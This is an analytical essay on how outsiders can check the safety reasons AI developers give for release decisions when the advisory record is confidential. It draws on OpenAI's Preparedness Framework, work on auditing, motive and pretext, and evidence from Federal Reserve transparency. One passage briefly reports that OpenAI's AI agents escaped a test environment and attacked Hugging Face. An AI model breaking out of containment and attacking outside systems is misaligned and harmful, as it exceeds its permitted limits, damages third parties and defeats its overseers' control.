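# Testing the safety reasons given for AI release decisions when the advice behind them is confidential

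## How a release decision is made and what the public is told

A release decision is a decision to release an AI model, restrict access to it, delay it, withhold it or withdraw it. Companies make most of the important ones, because only a few firms (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them) train the most capable systems, known as frontier models. Governments make some and influence others. When a model looks dangerous enough for the public to care, the decision-maker usually gives a safety reason. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) briefly states that the company holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Releases come with safety reasons too, and a company's claim that a model is safe enough to release needs checking as much as a claim that one is too dangerous.

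The stated reason is the justification given to the public. Before it is given, staff run tests and write reports, advisers make recommendations, some advisers may dissent, and lawyers may give opinions. The recommendations, dissents and opinions are the confidential advice, which decision-makers seldom publish.

### OpenAI's rulebook

Most large developers now have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes how a company sets risk thresholds before it reaches them, commits to specific protections at each one, and prepares to pause development or release if the protections are missing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they usually also include some promise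 of internal and external oversight. The details differ considerably between companies.

OpenAI's policy is a useful example because it describes the advisory chain in unusual detail. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records that the first version, from December 2023, created a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group. The version to use now is Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document to comply with new Californian and European law, but described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

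Version 2 may soon be replaced. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The next month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was preparing a new version. When OpenAI placed its model Astra in the framework's highest cybersecurity category on 1 September, the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version.

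### From the first test to the system card

Testing comes first. The framework concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. For example, a model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate a whole attack against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

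OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance the score on each test that would indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff are supposed to test a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, since a determined attacker would try to get the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the automated tests leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", which might include expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies, or work by external evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety arguments. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of the testing and the results in each category, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise them.

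Staff then write a Capabilities Report, which sets out the test results and anything that should affect how a reader interprets them. If the model has crossed a threshold, or looks likely to, a Safeguards Report follows. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to a protection, gives the evidence that the protection works, estimates the remaining risk and notes the limits of the information. OpenAI promises to give the public information about the results and the safeguards, but it does not promise to publish either report. Outsiders therefore normally read an account that the company prepared for them, which is different from what the advisers read.

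It has become harder to say who writes these reports. OpenAI (2025) described the preparedness team as the group that identified, forecast and quantified frontier capabilities and catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts senior people divide the work by subject, but the accounts differ on whether the result still counts as a team. A reasonable argument for the new arrangement is that it puts risk analysts next to the engineers who build the systems. But outsiders can no longer point to one group with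 a known leader and ask what it concluded. Version 2 names no author for the reports, so the change does not obviously break any of its rules. The dispute did not concern the Safety Advisory Group, which is a separate body.

The group that gives this advice consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members for one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The group reads the Capabilities Report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The fixed scores inform this decision but don't settle it, because the framework calls for a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The group then reviews the safeguards. It can find them sufficient and recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that they work, or find them insufficient and recommend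 stronger ones or a different kind of release. It also has to consider what similar models from other companies have already made possible.

OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decision and its reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The confidential advice in this case therefore exists in writing, but OpenAI has not committed to showing outsiders even a summary.

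The chief executive, or a designated person, makes the decision. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the advisory group's view as guidance to leadership. Under the framework itself, leadership may approve or reject a recommendation, accept whatever risk remains, and decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The public learns the outcome. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for a decision to deploy and any other decisive context about the model. This promise is fairly strong, but it does not cover whether leadership followed the group's advice.

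Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written for the new laws, OpenAI also records a justification for treating a model's risks as acceptable. The justification draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and must include the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives and now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can demand reports and review a decision, but the power to reverse one, if necessary, belongs to the board. In an earlier account of the committee's role, OpenAI said that company leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee therefore depends a good deal on what the executives tell it, although it can ask for more. Its review is also optional under Version 2, and the framework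 doesn't commit OpenAI to publish what the committee heard or concluded. In the November 2026 post, which is looser still, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas Version 2 has the group assess every deployment in scope. The post also covers decisions during training, many of them presumably minor, so the softer wording may mean little, but it is hard to tell from outside.

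Finally, when a developer releases a model, it normally publishes a system card alongside it to report the model's tests and safeguards. Some developers also publish a risk report, often with redactions, in which they use such results to argue for a conclusion about how much risk the models pose. The risk report is closely related to the safety case, a term engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a full safety case as a goal and states that it will be hard to make one as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

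A company may tell the public much less about a model that stays inside the company, perhaps only a paragraph in a blog post. OpenAI's disclosure promise covers "major deployments", and a plain reading of that phrase excludes a model that OpenAI never deploys.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

It helps to distinguish four things that news coverage of a release decision tends to treat as a single "safety reason," and the Astra announcement shows how. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explained that it had gathered more evidence since first suspecting that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and that it now believed Astra met that threshold.

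| | What it is | In the Astra case | Normally public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | The justification that the decision-maker gives in public | Astra meets the Critical threshold and so requires stronger safeguards | Yes |
| Supporting evidence | Test results and other facts on which the advice rests | The additional evaluations that OpenAI ran | In part, often as a summary |
| Confidential advice | Recommendations, dissents and opinions given to the decision-maker | Whatever the Safety Advisory Group recommended, and any disagreement within it | No |
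| Decision rule | The standard that links evidence to a decision, and the statement of who applies it | The definition of Critical, and the safeguards that the level requires | Mostly |

Even a very full system card may follow either a unanimous recommendation or a bitter split, because two competent advisers can read the same scores and disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough. Take GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws that OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company said that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and that the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Those figures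 support the "Critical" rating, but they don't show whether an adviser wanted fewer or more customers to have the model.

The same holds for access by external evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026. The access it described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* covers model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, nearly all of which is evidence.

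OpenAI can truthfully announce that it followed its framework in releasing a model even if its safety advisers disagreed, because the framework lets leadership reject their recommendation. Readers could take such an announcement to mean that the advisers agreed. The framework is less clear about whether leadership can reject their advice on the safeguards for a High model. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing whether they do. The power to make all final decisions and accept remaining risk suggests that the chief executive could overrule the group on that assessment and still comply, though a stricter reader could argue the opposite.

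Rules can also be incomplete when a company needs them. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached it while OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 text, and the announcement had its own section on the safeguards required. OpenAI seems to have been writing part of the rule at about the time it applied it. There may have been no better option, but a rule written that recently is a weaker check on a decision than one fixed a year earlier.

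### Publishing reasons and publishing deliberation

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes between transparency in process and transparency in rationale, which fits OpenAI's arrangement well. Transparency in process means publishing the deliberation that led to a decision, including who objected and what they argued. Transparency in rationale means publishing the reasons for the decision and the facts behind them. Mansbridge was writing about elected representatives, and thought it was defensible for them to negotiate in private if they explained the result properly afterwards.

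Version 2 gives the public a good deal of transparency in rationale, at least for releases, and almost none in process. This position is coherent and can be held in good faith. Its weakness is that a published rationale can be clear, detailed and well supported by evidence without being the actual reason for the decision. That reason could have been a commercial deadline or a legal worry. A record of the deliberation would help outsiders find out, but they do not get to see it.

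Governments face the same choice. They can restrict a model themselves, or influence a company's decision through law and private consultation. They rarely publish the advice they receive from officials, lawyers and intelligence agencies. A developer's own assessment sometimes relies on secret information too. OpenAI, for example, plans to consult US government bodies about nuclear risks because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

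Even government officials may not get to see a company's internal files. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that the company had broken its own internal policies and had so far answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. These are one side's claims, but if an attorney general with subpoenas has trouble getting the internal record, a customer or a journalist is unlikely to do better. They would have to check the stated reason using some of the evidence and most of the rule, without seeing the advice.

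## What a stated reason claims and which parts can be tested

A company's safety reason is usually only a sentence or two long, but it contains several claims, some much easier to check than others. Readers tend to accept or reject them all together. A claim is testable if some obtainable observation would count against it. If a company claims that its model found 40 unknown flaws in a web browser, the browser's maker could reply that it already knew about half of them. A claim to take safety seriously is harder to test, because it is hard to think of anything an outsider could observe that the company would have to accept as evidence against it.

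This way of thinking entered AI policy largely through *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020). They asked developers to make "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that people can judge more or less likely from evidence and arguments. Their examples of developers' promises include following the company's own rules on data use, which an auditor with the right logs could check, and acting broadly in society's interests, which nobody could verify. They thought many claims about AI development were too vague to assess with the little information developers published, and accepted that some important claims could never be verified.

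They also borrowed the scheme behind safety cases, which sets out claims, evidence and the arguments that connect the two. The scheme works well for claims about systems and practices. A reason for a release decision also includes a claim about why somebody made that decision, which is harder to handle this way.

### Six claims in two sentences

Suppose a company announces: "We are holding this model back because it can find software flaws and our safeguards are not ready. Our safety committee reviewed the decision." This statement contains six claims, some only implied.

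| Claim | In the invented statement | What would count against it | Who could observe that | Do they need the confidential advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The model can find software flaws, and the safeguards don't yet work well enough | Skilled testers repeatedly fail to find flaws with the model, or fail to get past the safeguards | External evaluators, and software makers who receive reports of the flaws | No, but they need supporting evidence or access to the model |
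| Standard | The company must not release such a model without working safeguards | The company's safety framework has no such rule, or the company ignored the rule last time | Anyone, if the framework is public | Rarely |
| Inference | The fact and the standard together require holding the model back | Another option, such as release to a few vetted customers, would also meet the standard | Anyone who can follow the argument | Not to find a gap, but perhaps to learn how the company would fill it |
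| Procedure | The safety committee reviewed the decision | The committee never met, or met after the decision | Insiders, auditors and regulators | They need a record of the meeting, but not always the advice |
| Decisive reason | Without the safety problem, the company would have released the model | The company had already decided to hold the model back for another reason | Insiders, and outsiders who watch what the company does later | It helps but may not be enough |
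| Condition for change | The company will release the model once the safeguards are ready | The safeguards are ready and the model stays back with no new reason, or it comes out without them | Anyone, if the company has defined "ready" | No |

The factual claim is nearly trivial as worded, although it looks the most solid. Simple scanning programs can find software flaws too. The company would have to name the kind of flaw, the software, the amount of human help and the success rate before a test could disprove the claim.

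The factual claims behind a decision to release a model are easier to check than those behind a decision to withhold one, though that doesn't make them more honest. One clear success proves that a model can do something, but a failure proves little, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. A company that withholds a model as too dangerous could therefore exaggerate at little risk, since its claim is hard to refute and outsiders can't run the model without permission. But if a company releases a model on the ground that it can't do something dangerous, a single user could prove the company wrong.

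Outsiders can check a withheld model in some ways. If the company says the model found flaws in some software and reports them to the software's maintainers, they can confirm that the flaws are real and new. Mozilla was in that position with the Firefox flaws that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Cyber. But maintainers cannot easily tell how much of the work the model did. An external evaluator would need to test the model itself to find that out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied how countries might check each other's models and found three difficulties that also apply here: the evaluator has to know that it is testing the right model, both sides have to protect their secrets, and the test has to measure what it is meant to measure. They were fairly pessimistic about the last, because the science of evaluation is young.

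Outsiders can check whether a company has the standard it appeals to by reading its safety framework, preferably in a copy dated before the decision. They can also look at how the company treated its previous model. If it released a similar model last year with weaker safeguards, either the standard has changed or the company doesn't apply it consistently. A company may have good reasons to change its standard. Test results can't settle whether the standard is a good one. Some of the standard may also be unwritten. OpenAI's framework calls for a "holistic judgment" by its advisers, so some of the criteria they apply may appear only in their confidential advice.

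Readers seem to check the inference less than anything else, although checking it requires no access. In the invented statement, the company goes from "our safeguards are not ready" to withholding the model from everyone. But it might have been able to offer the model to a few firms that defend widely used software, or to release a version without the dangerous skill. Perhaps its advisers considered both options and had good reasons to reject them, so the gap shows that the published argument is incomplete, not that the decision was wrong. Reasons for releasing a model can have gaps too, for example when a company tests for one kind of misuse and concludes that the model is safe in general.

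The evidence needed to test a claim about procedure depends largely on the claim's verb. A dated record of the meeting is enough to check that the committee "reviewed" the decision. To check that the committee "agreed" with it, somebody has to see the advice or talk to the members. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims about AI development, and when the advice is confidential, these may be the only ways to check that the committee agreed.

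A company that says it held a model back because the safeguards weren't ready is claiming that this reason was decisive. Nobody can observe what the company would have done if the safeguards had been ready, so the evidence is always indirect. It comes from what the company did in similar cases, the order in which things happened, and what the company does when its other reasons disappear. Similarly, a company that says it released a model because the safety tests went well implies that it would have held the model back if they had gone badly. The most useful evidence for that claim is a case where the tests did go badly.

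The condition for change is probably the easiest part of a stated reason to improve. As long as the company doesn't define "ready", it can declare the safeguards ready whenever it likes. If it instead said it would release the model after outside testers had spent four weeks failing to get working attack code out of it, anyone could follow what happened. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, make the general point that a disclosure leaves a record against which people can judge a developer's later claims and practices. Such a commitment would give the company less flexibility, and it might discover a new danger in week three. It could reasonably keep the right to change its mind, as long as it said that it had done so and why.

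### What later work added

The 2020 report described what makes a good claim and listed tools for checking it, including third-party audits. Later authors worked out in more detail who should see which information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more will never be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Public information rarely reveals, for instance, whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. They want independent auditors to have secure access to non-public material, including governance records and interviews with staff, and to examine how the company makes its safety decisions. Such an audit could test the procedural claim in the invented statement and would give some evidence of whether the reason was decisive.

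They also grade audits on four levels, by how much confidence the results deserve. They regard the lowest level as the best of current practice, and auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. Even a well-run audit would therefore leave a company some room to mislead.

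Charnock and colleagues, who write about models that developers use internally, propose publishing summaries of a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and sending the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. This matters for withheld models because a company can use a model every day without releasing it to the public.

### Sound reasons and decisive reasons

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which are considerations that favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are those for which a person actually acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*, 2016). A stated reason can be sound, decisive, both or neither. It is sound if it is a good normative reason, which requires the facts to be true, the standard to be defensible and the inference to hold. It is decisive if the decision would have been different without it.

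The invented company's reason would be sound but not decisive if its model is dangerous and its safeguards are weak, but it also has too few chips to serve the model to customers and would have waited until spring anyway. The reason could also be decisive but unsound. In that case, the company has plenty of chips and holds the model back only because of an alarming test result, but the test was faulty because the answers had leaked into the model's training data. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Galahad, whose false beliefs and crazy desires explain what he does without justifying it.

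A company often has several reasons not to release a model, and whether one of them is decisive depends on the others as well as on its own weight. Suppose release is worth 10 units to a company, and a safety problem and a chip shortage each count for 6 units against it. The total against is 12, so the company waits. If either problem disappeared, the company would release the model, so both reasons are decisive. Now suppose that at a second company each problem counts for 11. Either problem alone would stop the release, so removing only one changes nothing and neither is decisive. The second company gives safety more weight than the first does, but its safety reason is not decisive.

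Courts face the same problem when someone acts from both good and bad motives. Verstein (2018), in *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence*, gives the example of a boss who fires an employee partly for poor performance and partly out of illegal prejudice. Courts increasingly apply a "but-for" standard, which is the same as the test for a decisive reason: the employee wins only if the boss would have acted differently without the prejudice. The law has also used other tests, and Verstein's *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives* distinguishes between asking whether a motive was primary, but-for, sole, or simply present. In the example with two problems of 11 units, safety was present but was neither a but-for motive nor the sole one. Someone who complains that safety "wasn't the real reason" should therefore explain which of these they mean.

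### Pretext, mixed motives and sincere error

A company could issue the same press release whether its stated reason is a pretext, one of several motives, or a sincere error. The stated reason is a pretext if it was not one of the company's reasons for the decision. Motives are mixed if it was one of them but the company left out others. The error is sincere if the people giving the reason believe it but are wrong, either about the model or about their own motives.

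Different evidence distinguishes these cases. Internal messages showing that executives decided to delay the model a month before anyone raised a safety concern would suggest pretext, at least for the original decision. Minutes in which they discuss both the safeguards and the chips would suggest mixed motives. If the company tested the model in good faith and outsiders later found a mistake in the test, that is an error about the model. Establishing pretext requires showing that safety played no part, not just that it wasn't decisive (the legal test for pretext in government decisions has its own rules).

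People's errors about their own motives are the hardest to detect. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the classic work on these errors, describes a study in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost all denied that it had made any difference.

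Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their choices mostly work out what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that, rather than looking inward. In another experiment, which tested this idea, participants read a job applicant's file, rated the applicant, and then estimated how details such as her academic record or a spilled cup of coffee had affected their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the estimates closely matched the true effects, with a correlation of 0.94. For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31, meaning the estimates tended to run opposite to the true effects. People who had never seen the file and read only a brief description of each detail did about as well on intelligence and about as badly on liking, so the participants seemed to have no inside knowledge of their own judgments.

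The studies have weaknesses, and their authors admit several of them. Some shoppers may have suspected that position mattered and denied it to avoid looking silly. In some of the studies, the hidden influence may have been small, and people may have been right to name something else as more important.

More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. They used the choices to estimate how much weight each person had given to each attribute, then compared the estimates with what the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned money for accuracy, were noticeably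 worse at judging the weights than the person who had made the choices. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed this comparison. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured, including how insightful people believed themselves to be, predicted who would do well.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, and laid out the attributes in front of them. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A serious safety problem is normally both, so their work gives no reason to think that safety explanations are usually false. But safety is also the first explanation anyone would think of for withholding a dangerous model. An executive swayed by the fear of bad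 headlines, or by whichever option was presented last, might sincerely give the same answer, so the executive's sincerity is only moderate evidence about what caused the decision.

None of these experiments involved companies, where a decision may have no single motive. For example, three directors might vote to delay a model, one because of the safeguards, one because of the chips and one because of a lawsuit. Someone who wasn't present for the vote may then write the announcement. OpenAI's arrangement is simpler in this respect because one person makes the decision.

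Nisbett and Wilson also expected people's accounts to become less accurate as time passes, so a note the chief executive wrote on the day of the decision is probably better evidence than an interview a year later. The confidential advice would help too, but it records what the advisers said, and the chief executive may have accepted their recommendation for different reasons.

### Does motive matter if the reason is sound?

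One view is that a company's real motive doesn't matter if its stated reason is sound. If a model can break into hospitals' computer systems and its safeguards don't work, the company should hold it back, and the public is just as safe if the company was really waiting for chips. Likewise, a company that releases a safe and useful model to make money has done nothing wrong by wanting the money. On this view, outsiders should spend their limited time on the fact, the standard and the inference, which they have some hope of checking. Arguing about motives is slow and often unfair, and it gives people an excuse to ignore a good argument because they dislike the person making it.

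The other answer is that people use a stated reason to predict what the company will do next. Suppose a regulator decides not to impose a rule because the company has shown that it will hold back a dangerous model voluntarily. If the shortage of chips was decisive, the company has not shown this, and it may release its next dangerous model as soon as it has enough chips to run it. Brundage and colleagues, in the 2020 report, cite a definition of trust that fits this case: trusting someone means thinking they are likely enough to act beneficially, or at least not harmfully, to be worth cooperating with. A second problem is that outsiders can rarely check completely whether a reason is sound. They have to take the company's word for some of it, and if the company invents its reasons, they have grounds to doubt its facts as well.

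Each answer seems right, but for a different question. The company's motive has little bearing on whether this model should be available today, though it matters a lot to anyone who plans to rely on the company's judgment next year, which includes most regulators and customers.

### An illustrative calculation

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so outsiders can only adjust their confidence in a stated reason as evidence arrives. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a claim is true after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of the observation if the claim is true and divided by its probability if the claim is false. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the method.

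The hypothetical company claims that safety determined its decision. The alternative is that it didn't, either because safety was a pretext or because it was considered but made no difference. In that case, the real obstacle was the shortage of chips. An outsider with no strong view starts by treating the claim and the alternative as equally likely.

| Observation | Probability if safety was decisive | Probability if it was not | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
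|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 50% |
| The company publicly cites safety | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| An outside test confirms the capability | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 66% |
| The chips arrive and the company still withholds the model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 92% |

The public statement is almost worthless as evidence of motive, because a company short of chips would also prefer to cite safety. The outside test is stronger evidence, but many companies short of chips also have capable models. The estimate changes most if the commercial obstacle disappears and the company still waits, to its own disadvantage. Even if safety was decisive, the probability of seeing this is only 0.6, since the company might have finished its safeguards by then and no longer need to wait.

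Other observations would have lowered confidence. If the outside test had failed to find the capability, confidence would have fallen from 51% to about 17%. It would not have fallen to zero, because the company might have made an honest mistake or the test might have been poor. If the test had confirmed the capability but the company had released the model once the chips arrived, confidence would have dropped from 66% to about 46%. The result also depends on an observer's initial confidence. A sceptic who began at 10% would end at 56% after the same three observations that took the neutral outsider to 92%.

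We can multiply the ratios only if learning about one observation doesn't change how probable the others are, both when we assume that safety was decisive and when we assume that it wasn't. There are at least two reasons to doubt that this condition holds here.

A company looking for a respectable excuse would choose one that outsiders could confirm, and it would cite the model's skill at finding software flaws because it already knew they would confirm it. So even if safety was not decisive, the probability that the test confirms the capability, given the company's statement, might be 0.85 rather than 0.5. With that change alone, confidence that safety was decisive is only 53% after the test, and it is 87% after all three observations.

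The test result may also affect what the company does later. Once outsiders have publicly confirmed that the model can find serious flaws, releasing it would look reckless, so even a company that had only been waiting for chips might still hold it back. If this raises from 0.1 to 0.4 the probability that such a company keeps withholding the model, and the test's weight is unchanged, the final figure is 74%. With both changes, it is 63%, not far above the outsider's starting figure.

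Choosing better observations can restore some of the evidence's lost weight. An evaluator could test abilities that the company did not mention, which would make a carefully chosen excuse less useful. Outsiders could also look at how the company treated an earlier model whose dangers had attracted no publicity, because fear of looking reckless would explain much less of the company's behaviour in that case.

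## Why advice is kept confidential and what silence reveals

The advice behind a release decision would often be the best evidence about that decision, so a decision-maker who withholds the advice needs to justify the secrecy as well as the decision. The usual reasons are to protect candour among advisers, security, trade secrets and legal privilege. Redaction laws and freedom of information exemptions are mostly based on the same four reasons.

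### Four grounds for confidentiality

The argument from candour has three premises: good decisions depend on advisers who voice half-formed doubts, contradict their superiors and change their minds; advisers will do less of this if they expect outsiders to read what they said; and the damage to the decision outweighs whatever the public would gain. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, made this case to Congress in 1993. He argued that his committee could not work well if its members feared publication of their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" (quoted in Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*).

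This argument supports keeping discussions confidential, especially who said what. It gives little reason to withhold test results, because a model's score is the same whoever reads it. Staff who expect publication might choose easier tests, but a company can limit this by setting the tests in advance.

The security argument for confidentiality is that the advice contains details attackers could use and don't already have, and that the harm they could do with them outweighs the value of letting everyone else check the decision. This argument applies to working attacks, ways around safeguards and the steps for making a pathogen, but rarely to the advice's conclusion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop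 biological weapons. A company can disclose this without publishing any test questions. Summaries still carry some risk, because announcing that a safeguard has a weakness encourages people to look for it.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The trade secret argument for confidentiality is that the advice contains such information, that publishing it would give it to competitors for free, and that companies would invest less in research if this kept happening. Companies can easily apply this argument too broadly because almost any bad news costs them money. The argument doesn't cover business lost when customers learn that a model failed a safety test, because that news doesn't teach competitors how to build anything.

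Legal privilege keeps communications between client and lawyer confidential when the client is seeking legal advice. The rationale is that people need frank legal advice to obey the law, and that clients won't tell a lawyer the awkward facts needed for such advice if an opponent could later read the conversation. The privilege protects the conversation but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), so emailing a failed safety test to the legal department doesn't make the test privileged. However, a company that reveals part of its lawyers' advice may lose protection for the rest of the advice on that subject. A company facing lawsuits therefore has good reason to publish none of it, even if the advice was entirely favourable.

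| Ground | What it covers | What the decision-maker could still publish | When it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Discussion, drafts, who said what | Test results, the final recommendation, the number of dissents | After some years, or once the advisers have left |
| Security | Working attacks, ways around safeguards, dangerous biological detail | The kind of capability, success rates, the recommendation, whether anyone dissented | When somebody fixes the flaw, though for biology perhaps never |
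| Trade secrets | Training methods, costs, unannounced products | Safety test results, the recommendation and its safety reasons, dissents on safety | When competitors catch up |
| Legal privilege | Requests for legal advice and the replies | The underlying facts, the safety advisers' recommendation and dissents | Normally only when the client waives it |

Suppose the file on a release decision has 40 pages: 12 of test results, 5 of attack details, 4 on training methods, 3 of legal advice, 15 of minutes, and a one-page recommendation. The four grounds justify withholding at most the attack details, training methods, legal advice, and minutes, which total 27 pages. A company that withholds the whole file needs another reason for withholding the test results and the recommendation.

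A company might have a reason to keep its advisers' recommendation confidential. A chief executive who knows that the public will learn of every rejected recommendation may press the advisers beforehand for the recommendation he or she wants. Publishing the recommendation could then make it less honest, even if nobody's remarks are published. This is a version of the argument that confidentiality protects candour, and it is an empirical claim about how advisers behave.

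### What happened at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), provides an unusually good test of how confidentiality affects what people say. Its 19 members meet eight times a year. Since the 1970s, staff had taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, then recorded over the tapes. Most members didn't know that staff also kept typed transcripts until October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could assume that new ones would be published too. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought no outsider would read it with what the same people said once they expected publication.

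Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to do so. They looked at 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and checked whether members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals in discussion, which is more revealing than the formal vote. Members voiced less dissent after the change. An earlier version of the paper (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) found this for opinions on both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's signal about where rates might go next.

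In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) give the counts for voting members from the same data, leaving out 1993. Members voiced 48 dissents among 325 opinions in 1989–92 (about 15%) and 27 among 320 in 1994–97 (about 8%). Formal dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13. Even in the earlier period, 27 of the 48 voiced dissents came from members who then voted with Greenspan, so a published vote can hide much disagreement. Meade (2005), who built the dataset, also found that members without a vote disagreed about the rate 19.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% for members with one.

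Swank and colleagues doubted that there was less to disagree about after 1993, because the committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and only five times in the earlier one. But other things changed too, including the membership, as the Clinton administration appointed economists with more academic backgrounds. Comparing the two periods can't fully separate these causes.

The published version, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), handles this better by comparing members with one another. People new to the Fed have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more than it affects veterans. Anything that influences everybody at a meeting, such as a recession, drops out of the comparison. The main analysis follows the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, over the four years before and the four years after. The researchers counted words,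 questions and numbers, and used software to sort the text by topic.

They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members present views of the economy that they have usually prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan says what he wants to do and the others respond. The second part should show more conformity because members have Greenspan's position to agree with.

| | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for newcomers, compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed |
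|---|---|---|
| Discussion of the economy | 10% more words, 53% more numbers | 48% more numbers, and a wider range of topics |
| Discussion of policy | 30% more words, 16% fewer statements, 29% fewer questions, 45% more numbers | 34% fewer statements, 52% fewer questions, 78% more numbers, and a 3.5% higher estimated chance of not dissenting |

All the percentages are relative to the average before the change. They support both sides of the usual debate about transparency. Newcomers came better prepared, or at least with more data, but they also took less part in the argument about what to do, kept to a narrower set of topics and spoke more like their colleagues.

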